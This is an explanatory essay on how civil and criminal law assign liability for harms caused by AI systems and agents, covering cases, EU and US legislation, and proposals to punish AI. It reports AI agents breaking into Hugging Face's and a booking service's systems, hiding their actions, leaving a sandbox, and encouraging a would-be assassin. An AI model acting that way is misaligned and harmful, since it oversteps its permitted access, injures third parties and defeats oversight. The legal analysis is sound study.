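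Strict liability in its purest form applies to things like dangerous animals. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places must pay if it hurts anyone, whatever precautions the owner took. The victim has to prove only that the defendant kept the tiger and that it injured her. The owner is liable whether or not the tiger meant to hurt her.

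Careful companies have the most to lose from strict liability. Take the firm that could spend $3 million on a test to cut the chance of serious harm from 10% to 2%, and suppose the harm would cost its victims $50 million. The firm's average costs under each rule would be:

| Rule | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $3 million |
| Fault liability | $5 million | $3 million |
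| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million |

Skipping the test would be careless, because the test costs $3 million and saves the victims $4 million on average. A court would probably find that the carelessness caused the harm, since the test would have prevented four such harms in five. Fault liability and strict liability therefore both make the test worth buying. The victims bear the remaining 2% risk under fault liability, while the firm bears it under strict liability.

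This can change whether the firm releases the system. If the system would earn $3.5 million before these costs, releasing it is profitable under fault liability but not under strict liability. The test and the remaining harm together cost $4 million, which is more than the system would earn, so strict liability gives the better result unless the system also brings large benefits that the firm is not paid for.

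### Risky agents without intentions

Some civil wrongs require a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires someone who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If only a machine made the statement, there may be no such person, and companies could escape liability by using machines to make statements for them.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to prevent this. Where a rule requires intent, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, courts should consider whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If the law expects more than reasonable care of a human, as it does of someone managing another person's money, it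 should expect the same when a program does the job.

Ayres and Balkin argue that lenient liability rules exist to protect human freedom. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear that an honest mistake would ruin them. They argue that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

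Liability can deter the company behind the program, though, and users may lose something if the company makes the program refuse to discuss politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious human speaker just because listeners want to hear him. They are right, but the law does excuse a speaker who is merely careless, so under their proposal a developer could be liable for a careless falsehood about a senator when a newspaper would not be.

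They apply the idea to a chatbot that invents crimes when asked to list a person's offences. They compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a language model does not research a story before publishing it. Its developer should choose training material with care, test the model, filter its output and deal with new problems as they appear. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design. A user who publishes the invented crimes may also be liable.

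The proposal contains two ideas about who pays. Under the first, a business answers for its AI agent as it would for a human agent, so it cannot lower its duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. The garden centre would therefore pay if the robot drove worse than a careful driver would have. Under the second, people pay if they were careless in designing, training or supervising the machine. If everyone involved was careful and the robot still drove badly, the pedestrian gets compensation only under the first idea, which would close the gap that vicarious liability leaves.

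Ayres and Balkin wrote that AI agents, at least those available in 2024, lack intentions "in the way that humans do". The evidence that AI agents have something like beliefs and goals has grown since then, but this barely weakens the proposal, because the court judged Menlove by an outside standard even though he had intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose letting courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a list of factors, without making the system a legal person.

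### A chatbot that answered for itself

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could pay full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required passengers to apply before the flight. It pointed out that the chatbot had given him a link to the correct policy.

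In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and it awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. It didn't need to decide whether the chatbot understood the airline's policy.

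The case helped to inspire a law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, cites it as an attempt to blame the machine, but notes that no defendant had yet succeeded with such a defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

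Defendants keep all their other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. Business groups had objected that the bill might exclude all such evidence, but the Committee replied that it rules out only the claim that the AI caused the harm on its own. Claimants must still prove every part of their case, and one group that supported the law acknowledged that it "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof".

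The practical effect may therefore be small. A developer barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and much of the evidence would be the same. But the foreseeability argument is about what the developer knew and should have known, which is the right subject for a negligence case. The argument is much weaker if the agent had caused similar trouble before, as OpenAI's agents had before the attack on Hugging Face.

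According to Axios, a user in Australia told his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took away another person's place. Under a law like California's, neither the user nor the developer could blame the agent alone. But the person who lost her place would still have to prove that one of them was careless, and the value of her loss would barely cover the fee for an hour of a lawyer's time.

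### Google's invented scandal

AI summaries above search results have led to larger claims. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), issued on 28 May, concerned two German publishers. Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to anyone who typed one publisher's name. The resulting search produced a summary that began with "Yes" and accused the publishers of dubious business practices and of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It also connected them with unrelated companies.

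Google argued that a search engine only displays other people's information, so it has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. German courts had long accepted this argument for ordinary search results, but the Munich judges rejected it for the summaries, which they classed as Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports their reasoning that the summaries had their own wording and structure, and that Google alone controlled the algorithms. Above all, none of the sources contained the worst accusations, and the top one did not mention the publishers at all, so the publishers had no other website to sue.

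German law strongly protects opinions, and the court treated part of the summary as an opinion. But it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion was "the result of an algorithm" and nobody held it.

The court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not award damages. A claimant in Germany normally has to prove carelessness to get damages, but not to get an order like this one. The judgment is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

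Other claimants have lost. In September 2025 a court in Frankfurt accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as accused of embezzlement. The court found that the journalist who received the answer had reason to doubt it, partly because of OpenAI's warnings, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. The Munich judges gave less weight to a reader's ability to check, because the summary in their case did not indicate that it might be unreliable.

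The sums at stake are growing. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, is suing Google for $110 million over false search results, which it claims cost it $24 million in sales in 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

### Europe's new rules for products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

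The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. A maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared later if it came from the maker's own update, or from a missing security update the maker should have supplied.

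Someone with a broken hip would find it very hard to prove a defect inside a trained model, so the directive helps her in two ways. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that she shows is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

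The most important defence for AI developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Developers of the learning machines that Matthias described, whose mistakes no one could predict, might be able to use it. It would not be enough for a developer to show that it did not expect the harm, because the test is what anyone could have known. Member states can restrict this defence, so compensation for the same kind of accident may depend on the country.

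The directive also leaves out many of the harms that AI agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use for work. Hugging Face and the publishers in Munich could not have relied on it. A passenger in Moffatt's position could not either, because Moffatt lost only money.

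Each member state has to write these rules into its own law. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault claims easier by letting courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend on each country's law. The Munich judges relied on the German Civil Code because they found that the AI Act only allowed the publishers to complain to a regulator.

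### A driver, a car company and $243 million

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court divides liability between a person and the maker of an automated product. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

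In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set the compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million. It held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which serve to punish and deter rather than to cover a loss. Tesla's total was therefore:

$$0.33\times\$129\text{ million}+\$200\text{ million}\approx\$42.6\text{ million}+\$200\text{ million}=\$242.6\text{ million}$$

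McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant in the trial. In Florida, each party generally owes only its own share of the damages, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of $86.4 million. If the law had made every wrongdoer liable for the full amount, the victims could have collected all $129 million from Tesla, which might then have tried to recover part of it from McGee.

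The jury's division of fault seems fairer than the outcome of the Uber crash in Tempe, where only the safety driver faced criminal charges. McGee was careless, but Tesla had sold a system that drivers could easily trust too much. The jury did not have to decide whether Autopilot had chosen to drive on. But more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla still depended on blaming the company, because punitive damages in Florida require proof of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

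Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation. That would limit them to about $128 million and bring Tesla's total to about $170 million. The victims' lawyers replied that the limit was three times the full $129 million in compensation, which would put it well above what the jury awarded. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

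### Who would pay under the reforms

The Trump administration has said it prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether that law is strong enough, and that few precedents show how careful developers must be or who pays for the damage a rogue agent does. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found serious gaps, especially for model developers.

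The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. A claimant could win by proving that the developer was careless in its design or warnings, that the product did not meet an express promise, or that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". This is still much milder than the tiger rule, because a claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A developer that had taken all possible care would probably have adopted that alternative already.

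The bill would do more to help victims collect damages. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money from the developer. Developers could not use contracts to escape liability. But if both contributed to the harm, each would owe damages only for the part it caused.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October 2026, focuses on third parties, such as strangers whose computers an agent attacks. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for them to sue developers. A developer could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and stop them from using contracts to pass the cost on to others. Senators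 Hawley and Murphy want both civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

Custers, Lahmann and Scott would spread liability among everyone who has partial control of a system. How much this helps a victim depends on whether each party owes the whole sum or only a share. In the Tesla case, the difference between the two was $86.4 million.

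Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have borrowed a scheme from medieval English law on animals. As Farrar explains, their "canine" framework sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held responsible for them. They call a low-risk system with an owner a Pomeranian, such as New York City's business chatbot, which told shopkeepers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city or company responsible for such a system must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. They call a dangerous system with an owner a pit bull, such as one that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first, and it needs closer regulation.

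Low-risk AI systems without an owner are like foxes, and dangerous ones are like wolves, which medieval England exterminated. An open-weight model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, and society mostly tolerates it. Its creator might still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. A network of agents that earned its own money and created more agents could be like a wolf.

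The framework is more useful for identifying which systems need attention than for deciding a lawsuit, because it leaves open what a victim must prove. It can also be hard to tell which category a system belongs in. The Harvard group see the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf problem, but a pit bull that had slipped its lead seems a closer comparison, because OpenAI owned the agents, employed the people who were supposed to watch them and had the money to pay damages. If losing control of a dangerous system were enough to make it a wolf, owners would benefit from controlling their systems less carefully.

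The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who pays | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Whoever designs, uses or hosts the AI | Conduct below an objective standard, usually reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly the developer; the deployer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, or if the developer cannot pay | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect |
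| CLAIM Act (draft) | The developer | Harm by its agent, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute | The developer of a frontier model | Harm by the model, without proof of carelessness |
| Custers and colleagues | Everyone with partial control | That each party had some control |
| Canine framework | The owner, if there is one | Depends on the risk; for an ownerless system, malice or extreme carelessness by its creator |

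### Innovation, insurance and ruinous harms

Kahn warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push developers into competition with their own customers. A developer liable for what its customers do with a model may prefer to sell the finished service itself, so that it can control how people use the model. Some policymakers would therefore offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for good behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this the "carrot" approach, in which companies earn immunity through measures such as outside audits. A 2025 California bill would have given developers a presumption in their favour if they held a private safety certificate.

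The California Senate Judiciary Committee objects to immunity in general because it removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. In the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, sponsors Durbin and Hawley add that liability leaves companies free to innovate because it does not prescribe how they must build their systems. This is a fair point against detailed regulation, but it doesn't answer the worry about open-weight models, whose developers can't control copies or charge for the risk. Keeping a fault standard for those developers might be a reasonable compromise.

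Insurance could make liability work better, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to charge careful companies less. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how this can spread good safety practices and make businesses more willing to use new technology. But Tech Policy Press reports that insurers such as AIG and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. A company that cannot buy insurance may stop using AI, or keep using it and be unable to pay when something goes wrong.

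Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by raising the cost of insuring them. Suppose users of an AI service each lose an average of $10 a year under a fault rule, and strict liability would make the company careful enough to cut this to $8. If users can insure themselves for $1.20 per dollar of expected loss, the fault rule costs them $12 each. If the company's liability insurance costs $2 per dollar of expected loss and the company adds this to its price, strict liability costs them $16 each, leaving them safer but worse off overall. The argument is strongest for customers, who pay the higher price, and much weaker for strangers such as Hugging Face, which would gain the protection without buying the service.

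Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. According to Kahn, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately prepared for an AI-caused disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected payment is only $20 million. A $200 million precaution that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the company's expected payment by only $10 million, so even strict liability would give the company no financial reason to take it.

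The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed dealing with this through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk of disaster before one happens. Governments can also require precautions in advance, but the penalties for ignoring them may be small too. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's 2025 law on advanced AI caps financial penalties at $1 million.

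The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, federal law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and it later added a shared fund that all of them must pay into after a serious accident. In return, the law limits their liability. A similar fund for AI would mean that victims' compensation did not depend on one developer's wealth, but careful companies would have to help pay for the harm careless ones cause.

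## Criminal law and the intent of a machine

A criminal court, unlike a civil one, usually has to ask what somebody intended, because most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty mind. A woman who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel is a thief if she knows it is his, but not if she honestly thinks it is hers. If an AI agent takes something that nobody who built or used it wanted it to take, every human involved may lack a guilty mind, and the law does not treat the agent as having a mind.

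According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil thinks an AI agent may act in ways that would make a person a criminal, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This goes too far if it covers all liability, since a careless developer can still owe damages. It is often true of criminal liability, though that isn't always a fault in the law. If a healthy driver has a first seizure at the wheel and kills a cyclist, nobody is guilty and nobody should be. The law has a problem when people behave badly and escape conviction only because the crime requires a state of mind that none of them had.

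Some lesser offences do not require a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because there were rats in one of its warehouses. He had left sanitation to his staff, but he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined $250, and few people would want to imprison someone on that basis.

### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

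The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly copied, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. Applied to a firm whose agent breaks into another company's system unasked, they look like this:

| State of mind | Meaning | What a prosecutor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting to do the act or cause the result | Somebody at the firm wanted the agent to break in |
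| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Somebody was practically certain that it would |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Somebody saw the danger and ran the agent anyway, without good reason |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk | Nobody saw the danger, but a reasonable developer would have |

The Code also requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct for recklessness and negligence, so ordinary carelessness that would make someone liable in a civil case may not be a crime.

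Intent is the hardest mental state to find in the incidents of 2026. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to break into anything (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Knowledge is more open to argument. The attorney Elimu Kajunju thinks that only the first company whose agents broke into a system can say it didn't know they could, and that after several such incidents, the next one is at least knowing (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

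But knowing that agents can break in is different from being practically certain that they will. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 tests a year, each with one chance in 1,000 of a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is more than 99.99%, so the firm is practically certain that some test will go wrong. But a prosecutor has to charge it with a particular break-in, and the firm was almost as certain that the test in question would go safely. Similarly, a construction company that puts up enough towers can be nearly sure that a worker will die on one of them, but nobody would say that it knowingly killed him. If their precautions were poor, both companies are better described as reckless.

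A firm can't escape liability by choosing not to find out. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who switched off monitoring to avoid seeing break-ins could therefore be treated as knowing about them. OpenAI ran its July test without its usual monitoring, but nothing it has published suggests that it did so to stay ignorant. The warnings its staff had in May would be better evidence of recklessness or negligence. Which one they support depends on whether the people who approved the test understood them.

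### The American hacking statute

The central offence under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, so recklessness is not enough. Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, adds that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to this statute for a charge "as the statute exists today".

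One part of the Act does cover recklessness, but only where someone intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. This part of the Act would help prosecutors only if someone had also intended the agents to enter without authorisation.

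Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program crashed a good part of the internet in 1988. Morris had not meant to crash anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and only the entry had to be intentional. OpenAI's defence would be stronger because it did not want its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

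If the law counted an agent's beliefs, it would have to treat agents differently depending on what they believed. Techdirt reports that Anthropic told some of its models they were in a simulation. A configuration error had left them connected to real systems, and when they found a way out, they took it to be part of the exercise. A human tester who made that mistake would have a good defence, because she would not have known the facts that made her access unauthorised. The OpenAI agent that noted it was attacking a third party would have a much weaker defence.

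For now, the law doesn't count a machine's intentions. The statute at issue in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in August that "whoever" means a person, which here includes companies. Perplexity makes an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users, although Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it away. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and found that the user was probably accessing Amazon's computers with the tool's help. It therefore lifted an order against Perplexity. It also noted that courts should resolve any ambiguity in the statute in the defendant's favour, even in civil cases, because the statute is mainly criminal.

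The same reasoning could count against OpenAI. If access by a tool counts as access by its user, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the user in the Hugging Face case, because it set the task and had no outside customer. OpenAI would then be the one that entered the system, but that would not establish that it intended to. The ruling may not apply that broadly, however. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court as saying that it was not deciding "the broader landscape surrounding agentic AI".

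California's computer-crime statute also covers anyone who "causes" a computer "to be accessed", which seems to describe what OpenAI did. But the person must do so knowingly and without permission. Victims who sue under the federal Act face the same obstacle as prosecutors, because they must show a violation of its criminal provisions as well as a loss of at least $5,000.

Prosecutors have shown little interest in a test case. By 24 September the FBI had not announced any investigation. Tucker reports that its director, Kash Patel, told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude anyone who created one by accident. Techdirt relays a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that the Justice Department might be more interested in a case if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

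On 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked a Senate subcommittee to take any long report on the Hugging Face attack and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the element missing from the real case, a human being who knew what he was doing. It is unsettling that a company may be safer from prosecution if its software breaks into a competitor than if its staff do.

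According to Roll Call, Ohm said criminal law has a place, but that the intent standard was written for human perpetrators and would sometimes get in the way. He did not conclude that prosecutors should simply treat agents as employees, and most of his remedies were civil. He thought regulators could use the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, and victims could use state tort law. LaCasse reports that Ohm also suggested amending the hacking statute to let people sue developers and deployers over an agent's attack, with strict liability for serious injury or death.

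### Looking for a human defendant

If a man sends a six-year-old into a shop to steal a watch, the law treats the theft as his own. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 to treat AI systems the same way when a programmer or user has one commit a crime. This is surely right for someone who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account, although a court hardly needs the doctrine there, since it can treat the AI as a tool, like a burglar's drill. The doctrine does not help if nobody set out to commit a crime.

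AI agents that hire people make it more likely that no human involved in an apparent crime has criminal intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that an agent with a credit card can already recruit workers through online platforms. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap camera, and the agent pays a courier to collect one from a stranger's porch. The courier thinks the parcel belongs to his customer, and the user thinks the agent is comparing prices. Each did part of what would be theft if one person had done it all knowingly, but neither is guilty of theft because neither meant to steal.

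An AI system can also encourage a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it replied "I'm impressed". He later broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and was punished for it. English law requires very little encouragement. Krook cites a case in which the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough to say "oh goody" to a man who announces that he is going to kill your wife. Krook therefore thinks a person who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and nobody has shown that the chatbot or its maker did.

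Hallevy's next proposal covers people who did not intend the crime but should have foreseen it. In some places, an accomplice to one crime is also guilty of another that was its natural and probable consequence, as when a robber's driver is held responsible because the robber shot a guard. Hallevy imagines an autopilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the autopilot treats him as a threat and kills him. If the programmer had built the system to commit some other crime, Hallevy would hold him responsible for the killing as if he had intended it. If the programmer had planned no crime and was only negligent, he could be guilty only of an offence that requires no more than negligence.

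The proposal therefore changes little for most AI companies. OpenAI's test was not a crime that led to a worse one, and negligent hacking is not an offence. The stronger half of the rule is also controversial, because it makes people guilty of crimes they merely failed to foresee. Britain's Supreme Court abandoned a related rule in 2016, holding that even someone who foresaw an accomplice's further crime is not guilty of it unless he intended to assist or encourage it.

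Recklessness in design or deployment better describes what AI companies are likely to do wrong. Whether it is a crime depends mainly on the harm. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, prosecutors could consider manslaughter, for which recklessness is often enough. If the same agent only copied the hospital's files, prosecutors would have to prove intentional access under the hacking statute. This makes some sense because a death is worse than a data breach, but it means a company can take the same unjustifiable risk many times and commit no crime until somebody dies.

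Krook would fill the gap with new offences. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards would commit a crime of intent. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. The rule for workers seems harsh on the courier. If everyone really knows that such errands are often thefts, a negligence offence would already cover him.

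In American federal law, a company is also guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent that hacks a competitor to finish its task seems to meet these conditions, except that it is not an employee. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with long experience of hacking cases, told TechCrunch that an AI agent is not like an employee, and that victims would probably fail to prove that a language model meant to break in. Raj similarly thinks that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to the company.

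Prosecutors could instead try to combine what several employees knew. In 1987 an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, reasoning that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. This approach would suit a company where some people saw the warnings in May and others approved the tests in July, and it would prevent the company from benefiting from its own poor communication. But by combining employees' knowledge of a risk, prosecutors could prove, at most, that the company knew about the risk, not that it intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

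### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the hacking statute. LaCasse described it as a plan to introduce a bill, while Graham reported that the senators had introduced it. In mid-October it was still a proposal.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. The US and state attorneys general could prosecute developers and operators, including for attempts and conspiracies.

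"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the bill would require much less than the intent that the statute now requires of developers. That condition would exclude hardly any developers of leading models, because all of those models can now do some hacking. OpenAI could not have denied meeting it in July, since its test was meant to measure how well the models could hack. Liability would depend almost entirely on whether the precautions were reasonable, as in a civil negligence case.

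The rule for operators is less clear. According to 葉, the operator must know what the agent will do, which would rarely be true of an agent that acted unasked. Roll Call describes the bill as covering "reckless deployment", which would also include an operator who saw the danger and ignored it, so the two accounts would lead to different outcomes in many cases.

Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. This seems right for those who understood the danger and went ahead anyway, but severe for those who overlooked it, particularly if the agent did no lasting damage. British bribery law offers a milder model. A company commits an offence, punishable by a fine, if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for AI agents would not require proof of what the agent or the directors were thinking.

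### Punishing the AI system

Hallevy's most radical proposal is to convict the AI system itself. He argues that a machine can meet the mental requirements of many crimes, because these are only things like awareness of the facts and a goal, and a machine can take in information and pursue an aim. He also matches each punishment to a counterpart for software, such as deletion for the death penalty and a fixed period out of use for prison.

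In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined whether the law should punish AI systems for what they called "Hard AI Crime", where a machine does something criminal and there is no identifiable person to convict. They found a better case for punishment than most lawyers expect. The law already convicts companies, which have no minds apart from their members', and some offences require no guilty mind. Punishing an AI system might also deter the people who make and use such systems, and it would let the state condemn what happened to the victim.

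Even so, Abbott and Sarch decided against punishing the system, because the law would have to change radically, the costs could be high, and smaller changes would achieve most of the benefits. They preferred to adjust the criminal law that applies to people, for instance by making a designated person responsible for a system, and to expand civil liability where necessary. Krook also rejected punishing the system, on practical grounds.

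In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor accept that nobody can properly blame today's machines, but argue that a machine could still be deterred. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. Economists often model criminals as people who compare the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. People do this badly, but an agent that maximises a score may do it rather well. If manipulation earns the agent 100 points and it has a 30% chance of being caught, a penalty of more than about 333 points means it can expect a higher score from trading honestly.

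The calculation holds only if the agent counts the penalty as a loss. Only the developer can train it to count a court's fines that way, so the threat would work mainly through the developer, who also needs a reason to do that training. The agent might also lower its chance of being caught instead of behaving better. If that chance fell to 10%, the 333-point penalty would no longer deter it. According to 葉, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done.

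The more basic objection is that punishment without blameworthiness is only a way of controlling a risk. A doctor who isolates a patient with a dangerous infection may confine him as strictly as a prison would, but she is not punishing him, because he did nothing wrong. Nerantzi and Sartor largely accept this, since they want their scheme to be separate from criminal law. If a system deserves no blame, it seems better to speak of withdrawing or retraining it. Engineers can do either without a trial as soon as they find the fault, even if the system has not yet harmed anyone. Calling it punishment would add only public condemnation. Victims might value that, but it would make more sense addressed to somebody who could understand it.

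### Britain's law on self-driving cars

The British Parliament has legislated for self-driving cars without addressing whether a machine can have intent. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally not guilty of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

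The immunity has limits. The person must stay fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car asks her to take over, she has a set period to do so, and after that she is responsible for the driving again. The immunity would not have covered Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, because Uber's test car needed somebody to watch the road. It also does not cover the driver of a car with an assistance system like Tesla's Autopilot.

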